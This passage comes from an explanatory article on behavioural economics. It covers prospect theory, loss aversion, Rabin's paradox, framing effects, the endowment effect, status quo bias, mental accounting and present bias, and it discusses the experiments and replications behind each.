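$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{0.88} & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

Because the exponent is below 1, each additional dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. Gaining $200 feels less than twice as good as gaining $100, which is a reason to take the sure 500 in the first problem. Losing $200 also feels less than twice as bad as losing $100, which is a reason to gamble in the second.

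The 2.25 is the loss aversion coefficient, often written λ, meaning that a loss hurts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size pleases. Tversky and Kahneman estimated it from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. Each student spent three hours comparing gambles with sure amounts and was paid a flat $25. When asked how large a prize they would need to accept a gamble with equal chances of winning it and losing $100, the students gave a median answer of $202.

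Another comparison shows how much choices depend on the zero point. The students compared two even-chance gambles, one to win $50 or lose $20 and the other to win some larger amount or lose $50. To accept the extra $30 of possible loss, they wanted an extra $62 of possible gain. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to every amount, so that the first gamble paid $50 or $120 and the second paid $20 or some larger amount. Now the students wanted only $29 extra to make up for the $30. If people judged gambles by their total wealth, adding $70 should hardly affect their choices.

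### Weighting the probabilities

Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights. For gains, the 1992 weighting function is

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{0.61}}{\left(p^{0.61}+(1-p)^{0.61}\right)^{1/0.61}}$$

and for losses 0.69 takes the place of 0.61. A 1 per cent chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.06, a 10 per cent chance 0.19, an even chance 0.42 and a 99 per cent chance 0.91. Impossibility and certainty keep their weights of 0 and 1, so the function is steep at both ends and fairly flat in the middle. Tversky and Kahneman thought people notice a change in probability most when it is close to one of these two limits. (Some economists think the distortion comes from the difficulty of working out what any gamble is worth.)

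Decision weights account for Allais's paradox. Raising the chance of a prize from 99 per cent to certainty adds 0.088 to its weight, while raising it from 33 to 34 per cent adds only 0.005. In the first choice, people give up a slightly larger prize to remove a 1 per cent risk, which seems worthwhile. In the second, the extra percentage point adds too little weight to make up for the smaller prize.

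Now take an even chance to win $110 or lose $100. On average it pays $5. Prospect theory values it at

$$0.4206\times110^{0.88}-0.4540\times2.25\times100^{0.88}\approx26.3-58.8=-32.5$$

Doing nothing has a value of zero, so the person refuses. The refusal comes almost entirely from loss aversion. If the loss-aversion coefficient were 1 instead of 2.25, the gamble would have a value of about +0.2, and the person would narrowly accept.

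With these numbers, someone would need a possible win of about $274 to risk losing $100, but the median student in the same experiment asked for $202. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formula to each of 25 people separately and published the medians, so it may not match even the typical answer to a particular question. They trusted the shapes of the curves more than the estimates.

### Repairing the first version

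The 1979 theory weighted the probability of each outcome separately, which goes wrong when a gamble has many outcomes. For example, a 90 per cent chance of $100 is clearly better than a ticket that pays $91, $92 and so on up to $99, each with a 10 per cent chance, and otherwise nothing. But each of the ticket's nine prizes gets a weight of 0.19, for a total of 1.68, while the 90 per cent chance of $100 gets 0.71. Under the theory, the ticket is therefore worth more than twice as much as the better gamble.

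Kahneman and Tversky knew about the fault, so in 1979 they assumed that people throw out obviously inferior options before evaluating the rest. Others found it too, as Wakker (2025) recounts in *The History of Prospect Theory for Risk and Its Future for Ambiguity*. When the *Journal of Political Economy* published a similar model by the economist Jagdish Handa, ten people wrote in to point out the problem. One of them, John Quiggin, then a master's student in Australia, also had a solution.

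Quiggin ranked the outcomes and applied the weighting function to the chance of getting *at least* a given amount. An outcome's weight is the amount by which including it raises the weighted chance. For the ticket, the $99 prize gets the weight of a 10 per cent chance, 0.19. The $98 prize gets the weight of a 20 per cent chance minus that of a 10 per cent chance, which is 0.26 − 0.19 = 0.07. The nine weights add up to the weight of a 90 per cent chance, 0.71, so the ticket is worth less than the $100 gamble, as it should be.

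Tversky and Kahneman adopted this method in 1992, ranking gains from the best down and losses from the worst up, and called the result cumulative prospect theory. Wakker had written the same formula a few years earlier. He noticed that the weights in a gamble with both gains and losses need not add up to 1 (in the $110 example they add up to 0.87), wrongly concluded that the formula still had the old fault, and threw the paper away.

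Tversky and Kahneman conceded that the repaired theory could no longer explain why people sometimes choose an inferior option when its inferiority is hard to spot.

### Lotteries and insurance

Together, the two curves predict four different attitudes to risk. For a gamble with one possible gain or loss *x*, the equivalent sure amount *c* satisfies *v*(*c*) = *w*(*p*)*v*(*x*), so *c* = *x* × *w*(*p*)^(1/0.88). The loss-aversion coefficient cancels when the gamble involves only losses, because it multiplies both sides. The table compares this prediction with the median sure amounts that the 25 students treated as equivalent.

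| Gamble | Average result | Students' sure equivalent | Formula | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance to win $100 | +$95 | +$78 | +$77 | Cautious |
| 5% chance to win $100 | +$5 | +$14 | +$10 | Risk-seeking, as with lotteries |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$84 | −$83 | Risk-seeking |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 | Cautious, as with insurance |

At high probabilities, both curves make people cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses, because people give a 95 per cent chance too little weight and diminishing sensitivity has the same effect. At low probabilities, the curves have opposite effects. Diminishing sensitivity alone would make a 5 per cent chance of $100 worth only $3.32, but people treat the 5 per cent as if it were 13 per cent, which raises the value to about $10. This overweighting leads people to pay more for a lottery ticket than it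 returns on average, and homeowners to pay more for fire insurance than the expected cost of a fire.

Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four attitudes, though some of their individual choices were exceptions. Larger payments don't seem to remove the preference for long shots. Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1991 experiment in which master's students in Beijing could earn about three times their monthly income in a single session, and still, on average, priced a 5 per cent chance of winning at about three times its expected value.

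The theory is less reliable for very small probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may either greatly overweight them or ignore them, so the theory doesn't predict whether someone will insure against a one-in-a-thousand flood.

### Why wealth cannot explain refusing small gambles

*Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) showed that the standard economic model has absurd consequences if it is used, instead of prospect theory, to explain why people refuse to risk $100 to win $110. In that model, people dislike risk because extra money matters less to them the richer they are.

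Suppose a woman would refuse an even chance to lose $10 or gain $11, however rich or poor she was. If she maximises expected utility, the next $11 must be worth no more to her than the last $10 she has. Each of those next 11 dollars is therefore worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much to her as each of the last 10.

We can divide her wealth into blocks of $11. Each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before, so the top ten dollars of a block are worth no more, on average, than all eleven. The average dollar in any block is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as the average dollar in the block below. If she were $220 richer (20 blocks), an extra dollar would be worth at most (10/11)<sup>20</sup>, or about 15 per cent, of what it is worth now. If she were $880 richer, it would be worth at most about one two-thousandth.

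Let the average dollar in the block just below her present wealth be worth 1 unit. All the money she could ever win is then worth at most

$$11\times\left(\tfrac{10}{11}+\left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^3+\cdots\right)=110$$

Losing $99 would cost her nine blocks, and each block going down is worth at least 1.1 times the one above it:

$$11\times\left(1+1.1+1.1^2+\cdots+1.1^8\right)\approx149$$

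So she must refuse an even chance to lose $100 or win a billion. By the same reasoning, someone who always refuses an even chance to lose $100 or win $110 must refuse an even chance to lose $1,000 or win any sum, however large.

Rabin's argument doesn't need the refusal to hold at every level of wealth. Someone who refuses an even chance to lose $100 or gain $105 whenever she has less than $350,000 would, with $340,000, also refuse an even chance to lose $4,000 or gain $635,670. Nobody behaves like this, so the refusal of small gambles must have another cause. Rabin proposed loss aversion, which makes a person wary of any bet that could leave her below the reference point but doesn't make large prizes worthless to her.

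The economist Paul Samuelson had a colleague who turned down an even chance to lose $100 or win $200 but would have accepted a hundred such bets together. Samuelson proved that this pair of choices violates expected utility theory if the colleague would refuse the single bet over a wide enough range of wealth. He thought his colleague was mistaken, but Rabin disagreed and faulted the theory. Rabin wrote that a good lawyer could have anyone who refused the hundred bets "declared legally insane", since they pay $5,000 on average and lose money about once in 2,300 times.

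According to Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied that Rabin's argument refutes expected utility of wealth but not expected utility of income. They are correct, but a person who evaluates income separately from wealth is already judging changes from a reference point. They keep the mathematics of expected utility but give up the assumption Rabin was attacking. Loosening the mathematics instead doesn't obviously help, since Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, derived similarly absurd results for a broad class of theories without the independence axiom.

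Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2017), in *Resolving Rabin’s Paradox*, tested the cause on 77 students in Rotterdam. Of these, 88 per cent refused an even chance to win €11 or lose €10. When the researchers measured each student's probability weighting and adjusted the odds to cancel it out, 87 per cent still refused. They then offered the same final amounts in two ways. Some questions offered a separate €11 and a gamble to win €11 or lose €10. Others offered a separate €1 and a choice between a sure €10 and a gamble for €21 or nothing. The students chose the safe option 78 per cent of the time when they saw a loss and 62 per cent of the time when they didn't.

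The 16-point gap is evidence that the reference point matters. But 62 per cent of people were still cautious about a gamble with no visible loss, so loss aversion is probably not the only reason people turn down small bets.

### Do the findings hold up?

The choices that Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1979 have replicated unusually well. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) put 17 of the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, with the sums adjusted for local currencies and incomes. When they pooled the countries, they replicated the results for 94 per cent of the questions. When they analysed each country separately, 247 of 304 effects were significant in the original direction. About three quarters of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

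This is strong evidence for the certainty effect in Allais's gambles, the overweighting of small probabilities and the switch from caution to risk-seeking when gains become losses. It provides no evidence for loss aversion, because each question involved only gains or only losses, and the loss-aversion coefficient cancels out in such gambles. Kahneman and Tversky simply asserted in 1979 that most people dislike an even chance of winning or losing the same amount.

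In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) gathered 607 estimates of the loss aversion coefficient from 150 articles. They put the average at 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. This is a better figure than 2.25, which economists still use in models of financial markets even though it comes from 25 students choosing between imaginary gambles. Brown, Imai and colleagues reported in a 2021 draft of the paper that the estimates were skewed, with a median of 1.69, and that 94 per cent of them were above 1.

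*Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this. The researchers offered a representative sample of 1,000 Americans an even chance to win $10 or lose $12, a bet that loses money on average, and 60 per cent took it. Only 28 per cent of students at the University of Pittsburgh did. Economists who tried to predict the results were almost exactly right about the students, but expected the general public to choose the same way. Using a longer series of questions, Chapman and colleagues classed 57, 47 and 55 per cent of people in three representative samples as loss tolerant, meaning that they gave a loss less weight than an equal gain. The figures for students were 32, 22 and 16 per cent.

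Only 39 per cent of the representative sample preferred an even chance of $15 to a sure $5.90, compared with 49 per cent of the students. But the representative sample was more willing than the students to take gambles in which they could lose money.

The average coefficient can be near 2 even if half the public is loss tolerant. Most of the earlier research studied students, and among the Americans in the representative sample who were under 35 and had been to college, only 31 per cent were loss tolerant. An average is also a poor guide to how many people are on each side of 1. If six people have coefficients of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 2, 3 and 4, the average is 1.93 and half of them are loss tolerant. Most of the 607 estimates describe a whole group, so the fact that 94 per cent of them exceed 1 does not mean that 94 per cent of people have coefficients above 1.

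But some of the disagreement looks real. Chapman and colleagues point out that an earlier survey of the general population, which found a median of 2.38, offered 56 gambles, none of which lost money on average. Its answers therefore could not clearly identify anyone as loss-tolerant. If many studies had this defect, the average of 1.955 is too high. Lukasz Walasek and colleagues fitted a single model to the raw data from 17 articles and got an average of only 1.31.

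This matters for whether the departure from the standard model is systematic. An economist who assumes that everyone overweights losses will be wrong about the direction for perhaps half of Americans, whose errors will partly offset those of the other half. But the two groups differ systematically. Chapman and colleagues found that people with high scores on cognitive tests were more often loss averse, and those with low scores more often loss tolerant. Loss-tolerant people also gambled more, kept more of their assets in shares and had fewer assets in total.

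### The case against loss aversion

Some researchers doubt that losses generally weigh more than gains. The marketing scholars David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that much of the usual evidence, including the endowment effect (people ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it), could come from a preference for leaving things as they are. Turning down a gamble also leaves things as they are, so refusing an even bet fits both explanations. The psychologist Eldad Yechiam reviewed studies from before 1979 and argued that they had found extra weight on very large losses but often none on small ones, and that later authors had misreported some of those studies.

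Sceptics also object to how researchers measure the coefficient. If the possible gains in an experiment run up to $40 and the possible losses only to $20, a participant who judges each amount relative to its own range will seem to weigh losses twice as heavily as gains. The estimate also depends on how the gamble is offered. Bleichrodt and colleagues asked their students to accept or reject a single gamble because earlier work had found the most loss aversion with that wording.

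Inertia cannot explain all the evidence for loss aversion, however. When Tversky and Kahneman's students demanded $62 for an extra $30 of possible loss, they were choosing between two gambles and could not leave things alone, yet the coefficient was still about 2. Chapman and colleagues included several losing bets in their questions, so a lack of such bets cannot explain the loss aversion of the students in Pittsburgh. In 2020, Kellen Mrkva, Eric Johnson and colleagues answered Gal and Rucker with five samples totalling more than 17,000 people. They found loss aversion at every level of knowledge and experience, but less of it among people who knew more about what they were choosing. For example, car buyers who understood fuel economy were less loss averse about fuel economy, but not about a car's other features.

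## Preferences that change with wording, ownership and time

Prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes relative to a reference point. If so, their preferences should sometimes change when a researcher rewords a question, gives them an object such as a mug, or changes the date on which they will receive something. In the rational-choice model, these changes should matter only if they alter what a person stands to get.

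### Lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, told 152 students that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. Program A would save 200 of them. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72 per cent chose A. Another 155 students read the same story with the results given as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose C.

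But A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have switched between the sure option and the gamble had they read the other version. This breaks invariance, and psychologists call it a framing effect. Prospect theory predicts it, because "saved" prompts people to compare the result with 600 deaths, so they see gains and play safe, while "die" prompts them to compare it with no deaths, so they see losses and gamble.

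The effect replicates well. The first Many Labs project ran the disease problem in its 36 samples and found an effect a little over half as large as the original.

Tversky and Kahneman also changed people's choices by dividing a gamble into stages, in an experiment where one student in ten played for real money. Of 77 students, 78 per cent preferred a sure $30 to an 80 per cent chance of $45. Of 81 others, 42 per cent preferred a 25 per cent chance of $30 to a 20 per cent chance of $45. A third group of 85 heard about a game with a 75 per cent chance of ending at once with nothing. Players who got past this stage would receive either a sure $30 or an 80 per cent chance of $45, but they had to choose between these before the game began. In this group, 74 per cent chose the $30. Over the whole game, their options were a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance (0.25 × 0.8) of $45,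 the same as the second group's. The word "sure" seems to have made the $30 feel certain, although three players in four would never reach it.

People violated even the principle of dominance when they made two choices at once. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to choose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of winning $1,000, and also between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three per cent picked the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. Only 3 per cent picked the opposite combination, which gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, and so is better whatever happens. When 86 other students saw the combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. In a version with smaller, real stakes,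 60 per cent still chose the worse combination.

### Did the wording change the question?

The psychologist David Mandel proposed in 2014 that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". On that reading, the sure option might save more than 200 people in one version and let more than 400 die in the other, so it would be sensible to prefer it only in the first. With the original wording, 58 per cent of Mandel's participants chose to save 200 people and 26 per cent chose to let 400 die. When he wrote "exactly 200" and "exactly 400", the figures were 59 and 43 per cent.

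The gap halved, but Mandel had only about 38 people in each condition, so the change could easily be chance. In *Exactly*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) reported that they reran the test with about 98 people in each condition and found a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn used "exactly" in a yearly classroom version. Over two years, 63 per cent of his students chose the option when it was worded as saving 200 people, and 25 per cent chose it when it was worded as letting 400 die. In another experiment, Mandel asked people how they had read the numbers and found the usual effect only among those who had read them as "at least". He asked after they had chosen, though, so some may have picked the reading that justified their choice.

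The sure option is also described less completely than the gamble. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, whereas the gamble's description covers both of its outcomes. DeKay (2024) compared nine descriptions of the options as gains with nine as losses, in all 81 pairings. When the paired descriptions contained different information, the framing effect could change in size and even in direction. But the effect was significant in many of the nine pairs whose descriptions contained the same information.

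McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, defend people who respond to wording. Two logically equivalent descriptions can still tell a listener different things, because speakers don't choose their words at random. McKenzie earlier found that people were more likely to call a glass "half full" if it had previously been empty. A doctor who says that 85 per cent of patients survive a treatment, rather than that 15 per cent die, may likewise be hinting that this is a good result, and a patient who likes the treatment better after hearing about survival is responding to that hint.

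This is a good explanation of why people rate a single treatment or product differently when its description changes. It works less well for the two-stage game, because the students had all the numbers they needed and "sure" describes only what happens after a first stage that eliminates most players.

McKenzie and colleagues also question whether a rational person must have a preference between every pair of options. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20, with no exact figure in mind. If offered $15, she could reasonably sell it or keep it, and could make the opposite choice tomorrow. Similarly, a student may have no settled view about gambling with 600 lives, in which case neither programme would be the wrong choice.

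Someone who accepts this argument and still defends stable preferences has to say that the students had no preference for the wording to reverse. On that view the students made no mistake, but the view fits poorly with standard economic models, which assume that people can rank all the options and that their choices are evidence of that ranking. It also doesn't explain why the choices all shifted in the same direction, since without a preference they could just as well have shifted in different directions.

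### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

Invariance also requires that people rank options the same way however a researcher asks. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that they don't. A typical pair of bets was:

- **Safe bet:** a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, otherwise lose $1. It pays $3.86 on average.
- **Long shot:** an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, otherwise lose $1.50. It pays $3.85 on average.

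When offered a safe bet and a long shot, many people choose the safe bet but set a higher price on the long shot, a pattern known as preference reversal. Suppose a man would choose the safe bet, yet values it at $4 and the long shot at $5. If he is willing to trade at those values, a dealer can sell him the long shot for $5, let him swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $4. The man has then lost a dollar and holds neither bet, so the dealer can repeat the trades.

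Tversky and Kahneman attributed the discrepancy to anchoring. People pricing a bet start from the amount it could win, $16 or $4, and adjust too little for the chance of not winning it, while people choosing between the bets pay more attention to the chances.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to disprove the finding, according to Thaler and Imas in Chicago Booth Review. Their 1979 article listed thirteen ways to explain it away, including that participants had too little money at stake and that the experimenters were psychologists. They then paid people according to their answers and controlled for most of the other explanations. The reversals were at least as common as before. Thaler and Imas have since reproduced the effect, according to *Behavioral Economics Anomalies*, Markus' Academy's summary of a 2025 talk.

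A defender of stable preferences can still say that people's choices show what they want and that they miscalculate when they set prices. This is plausible, since few people have had to price a 35 in 36 chance of $4. But it means giving up on stated prices as a measure of value, and governments use surveys of what people would pay to decide what clean air or a park is worth.

### Mugs

In 1980, Thaler coined the term "endowment effect" for people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler tested for it in small classroom markets in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990). They gave 22 of 44 Cornell students a mug that sold for $6 at the campus bookstore. The owners marked the prices at which they would sell their mugs, and the other students marked the prices at which they would buy one with their own money.

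Since the mugs were handed out at random, about half of the 22 should have gone to students who valued them less than the typical student did, and those 11 should have been sold. The four rounds of trading produced only 4, 1, 2 and 2 sales. The median owner asked $5.25 for a mug, while the median buyer offered $2.25 to $2.75.

The same students had just traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for a fixed sum, which differed from person to person. Under the same rules, and with 11 trades again expected, they made 12, 11 and 10 trades in three rounds, so they evidently understood the market and were willing to use it. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that owners disliked giving up the mug but didn't mind giving up a token worth only its cash value.

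To find out whether sellers or buyers were responsible for the gap, Kahneman and colleagues added a group of "choosers", who marked at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Sellers and choosers faced the same decision, because both would go home with either a mug or cash. The median seller valued the mug at $7.12, the median chooser at $3.12 and the median buyer at $2.87. Buyers were therefore not especially reluctant to spend, and the gap came mainly from sellers, who valued the mug more than twice as highly as choosers did because they had been told it was already theirs.

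The endowment effect also occurs when no money is involved. In an experiment Jack Knetsch published in 1989, one class of students received a mug they could trade for a Swiss chocolate bar, and another received the chocolate and could trade it for a mug. In the first class 89 per cent kept the mug, while in the second only 10 per cent traded for one. When a third class simply chose between the two, 56 per cent took the mug.

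### Does the gap depend on the procedure?

Plott had failed to eliminate preference reversals, but he had more success with the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices for mugs. People who are used to haggling may ask for more than a thing is worth to them and offer less, even in an experiment that gives them no reason to. In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions* (2005), Plott and Zeiler combined every precaution they could find in earlier studies. Participants answered anonymously and learned how the experimenters would set the price. Each person named a price, and the experimenters then drew another at random. A seller who had asked for $4 would sell if the draw was $4 or more, and would receive the amount drawn. Asking for more than the mug was worth to her therefore couldn't raise what she was paid and might lose her a good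 sale. Participants practised this with lotteries for real money before pricing a mug, and the gap disappeared.

Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) repeated the procedure and also found no gap for mugs, but they found a persistent one for the lotteries. They pointed out that Plott and Zeiler's own unpublished lottery data contained one too. In *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, Plott and Zeiler (2010) answered an early version of this criticism by saying that the lotteries were only for training and that their abstract should have said so. They added that many of Isoni and colleagues' participants were plainly confused. For example, 28 per cent had put an irrational price on a "lottery" that paid 20 pence for certain.

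That reply would be more convincing if the mug result were secure. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, used Plott and Zeiler's procedure and still found a gap for mugs, even among people who had never made an obviously bad choice in the practice rounds. So misunderstanding is probably not the main cause. Something in the procedure evidently matters, though, since two teams made the gap vanish and a third could not.

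Ray Weaver and Shane Frederick offered a different explanation of the endowment effect in 2012. Simmons (2015), in *A Better Explanation Of The Endowment Effect*, finds it more persuasive than loss aversion. Suppose a mug is worth $1 to a woman who thinks that shops charge $3 for it. She won't pay more than $1 for the mug, but if she owned it she wouldn't sell it for $1, because she would feel cheated. If the mug were worth $3 to her as well, her buying and selling prices would both be $3. Weaver and Frederick repeatedly found that the gap between the two prices disappeared when people's own valuation matched the market price, which loss aversion doesn't predict.

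If owners simply multiplied a thing's value by about two, people with high buying prices should also have high selling prices. In *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept Are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2017) found that this link is weaker than economists had supposed, which is another difficulty for the loss aversion explanation. In an earlier review, *The Endowment Effect*, Ericson and Fuster (2014) still considered loss aversion the leading explanation, though they thought people might use several reference points at once.

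Fear of a bad deal can't explain the swaps of mugs for chocolate, which involve no prices. Plott and Zeiler argued in a later study that those swaps also depended on procedure, because an experimenter who gives someone a mug as a gift may seem to be recommending it. A defender of stable preferences therefore needs at least two explanations for the endowment effect, one for prices and another for swaps, and both may well be true. Kahneman and colleagues expected no effect for goods held for resale, and experienced traders do show less of it.

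### Leaving things as they are

Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is the current one. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser demonstrated it in 1988 by asking people to make imaginary decisions, sometimes with one option presented as the existing arrangement. In *Revisiting the status quo bias* (2021), Xiao, Piara and colleagues repeated four of the 1988 questions in two rounds, each with more than 300 Americans. In one question, a government commission divides its budget between safer cars and safer highways. The odds of participants choosing a given split were at least two and a half times as high when it was presented as the current budget as when it was presented as a change.

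The bias also appeared for investments and for job offers from colleges, but there was little sign of it when people chose the colour of a car they had ordered. This pattern is fairly consistent with stable preferences. As Xiao and colleagues note, changing the colour costs nothing and has no uncertain consequences. Moving to another college means leaving friends and risking an unpleasant department, even if the question doesn't mention either. Similarly, a commission's current budget is some evidence that somebody once thought it sensible.

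The same inertia appears in real decisions with more at stake. Drivers in Pennsylvania started with a full right to sue after an accident and could give up part of it for cheaper insurance; 75 per cent kept the full right. Drivers in New Jersey started with a limited right and could pay more for the full one; only 20 per cent did. Someone defending the drivers' rationality has to argue that switching was a real nuisance or that drivers took the starting policy as advice. If so, the difference may be weak evidence of how much drivers in either state valued the right to sue. Pension plans that enrol employees unless they object rely on the same inertia.

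### The lost ticket and the lost banknote

Tversky and Kahneman asked 183 people to imagine arriving at a theatre to buy a $10 ticket and discovering that they had lost a $10 note. Most (88 per cent) said they would still buy the ticket. They asked 200 others to imagine that they had already bought the ticket and lost it, and only 46 per cent said they would buy another.

Both groups are $10 poorer and can see the play for another $10, so someone who thinks only about total wealth should answer the same way in both cases. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people keep something like separate accounts for different purposes, a habit Thaler called mental accounting. A second ticket brings the account for the play to $20, which seems too much. The lost banknote doesn't belong to any particular account, so it hardly affects the decision.

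People also judge a saving by the purchase it belongs to. In another question, a shopper was about to buy a jacket and a calculator, and learned that the calculator was $5 cheaper at a branch 20 minutes away. When the calculator cost $15, 68 per cent said they would make the trip. When it cost $125 and the jacket $15, only 29 per cent did, although the total bill was $140 and the saving $5 in both versions. Shops' prices suggest that people behave like this with their own money. If shoppers worked equally hard to save each dollar, prices would vary between shops by about the same amount for cheap and expensive goods. But when one product costs twice as much as another, its prices vary about 1.86 times as much.

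A gambler who has lost $140 at a racetrack may see a $10 bet at 15 to 1 as a chance to get even rather than as a new risk. Tversky and Kahneman noted that bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day.

The theatregoers' choice can be defended on the grounds that paying twice for the same play would spoil the evening. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that framing can change how an outcome feels, and a person who knows she would spend the play resenting the $20 has a reason to go home. But if any feeling about a mental account counts as part of the outcome, it is hard to think of a choice that would violate the rational model. The calculator choice is harder to defend this way, because few people would enjoy the same $5 less if they had saved it on something expensive.

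### Now and later

Present bias means giving extra weight to the immediate moment, which constant discounting doesn't allow. The usual formula, which the economist David Laibson made popular in the 1990s, is

$$U=u_0+\beta\left(\delta u_1+\delta^2u_2+\delta^3u_3+\cdots\right)$$

*u*<sub>0</sub> is the utility a person gets now, *u*<sub>1</sub> is next week's, and so on. The discount factor δ shrinks the value a little for each week of delay, while β shrinks all future utility by the same proportion, however distant. If β is 1, the formula is ordinary constant discounting, and the lower β is, the stronger the present bias.

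A woman with a β of 0.7 can have $100 now or $110 next week. If, for simplicity, δ is 1 and a dollar is worth one unit of utility, the $110 is worth 0.7 × 110 = 77 to her, so she takes the $100. If both sums come a year later, she chooses between $100 in 52 weeks and $110 in 53. These are worth 70 and 77 to her now, so she decides to wait for the $110. When the year is up, the $100 is immediate, and she will switch to it if she can.

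Constant discounting can't produce this pair of choices. Someone who prefers $100 now to $110 next week must value a dollar next week at no more than 100/110, or about 91 cents, today, and would then also prefer $100 in a year to $110 a week later. Discounting at 91 cents on the dollar each week would also be strangely impatient, since it would make $100 in a year worth about 70 cents today.

Tversky and Kahneman compared this conflict between earlier and later preferences to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew that hearing the Sirens would make him want to steer towards them. People who foresee a change of mind can make it harder to act on, while those who don't will make plans and keep breaking them.

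Stefano DellaVigna and the economist Ulrike Malmendier found gym members who seemed to be doing this. In a study published in 2006, they followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs for three years. Members who paid a flat fee of over $70 a month went about 4.3 times a month, so they paid more than $17 a visit when they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. On average they lost about $600 over their membership. Those who paid by the month, and could leave at any time, were 17 per cent more likely to stay beyond a year than those who had signed up for a year at a time. They also let more than two months pass, on average, between their last visit and cancelling.

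Some people might choose a flat fee to commit themselves to exercising, because it makes each extra visit free, but that doesn't explain why they went on paying after they had stopped going. A defender of stable preferences can instead argue that members overestimated how often they would go. In a survey, gym users expected to go about nine and a half times a month, more than twice as often as members actually went. But such forecasts would themselves be a systematic error, in beliefs rather than preferences.

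### Money, effort and payday

Most early experiments on present bias offered people sums of money at different dates. But people don't always spend money when they receive it. Someone with savings who is offered $100 today or $110 next week can choose the $110 and spend $100 of her own today, so her answer depends more on her bank balance than on her patience. In 2012, James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger made early and late payments equally convenient and reliable, and found no present bias.

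In 2015, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Sprenger compared choices about money with choices about work, which people can't borrow or save. Students had to transcribe blurred Greek letters and complete simple Tetris games. They first divided the jobs between two later dates. When the earlier date arrived, they could divide them again, and they gave themselves about 9 per cent less to do that day than they had first chosen. Augenblick and colleagues estimated β at about 0.90 for work and 0.97 for money. In the example above, the woman takes the $100 only if β is below 100/110, or 0.91, so people with a β of 0.97 would wait for the extra $10.

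Stephen Cheung, Agnieszka Tymula and Xueting Wang pooled 81 estimates from 62 papers in a 2021 meta-analysis. The average β was 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards, and 0.87 overall after they corrected for publication bias. Taku Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer analyzed 220 estimates from experiments that let people divide a budget between dates, and also found present bias on average. Differences between studies came mainly from the type of reward, though it mattered less after a similar correction. The averages support a real but modest bias, which is weaker for money when researchers control payment more carefully.

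Some of the apparent present bias in choices about money may be distrust of the experimenter. A man who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a delayed payment will never arrive, however long the delay, would value $110 next week at $77, and the two sums a year off at $70 and $77. These are the same values that a β of 0.7 produced, but he has no present bias. This fits Andreoni and Sprenger's result, since the bias disappeared when the early payment was no safer than the late one.

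Others who choose a smaller, earlier payment may need the cash. In a 2016 study, Leandro Carvalho, Stephan Meier and Stephanie Wang surveyed low-income American households, choosing at random whether to ask each one shortly before or after payday. Those surveyed before payday looked more present-biased about money, but not about work. Someone with an overdue bill has a good reason to take $100 now over $110 next week, but that reason doesn't apply to the same choice a year from now.

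Neither distrust nor a shortage of cash explains why the students put off their transcription. If their preferences were stable, more of them than chance allows must have had a busier day than they expected. Augenblick and colleagues also offered the students a way to make their earlier plan binding, and those who put off more work were more likely to want it. A student who had merely had a busy week would have no reason to commit herself in this way. However, hardly any of the students would pay even a small fee to do so.

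## Whether the errors survive stakes, experience and markets

Most people in these experiments answered unfamiliar questions for little or no money. In Ritholtz's *Transcript* of a joint interview with Thaler, Imas recalls that economists used to care little about what college students did with a dollar, because they wanted to understand chief executives and professional investors.

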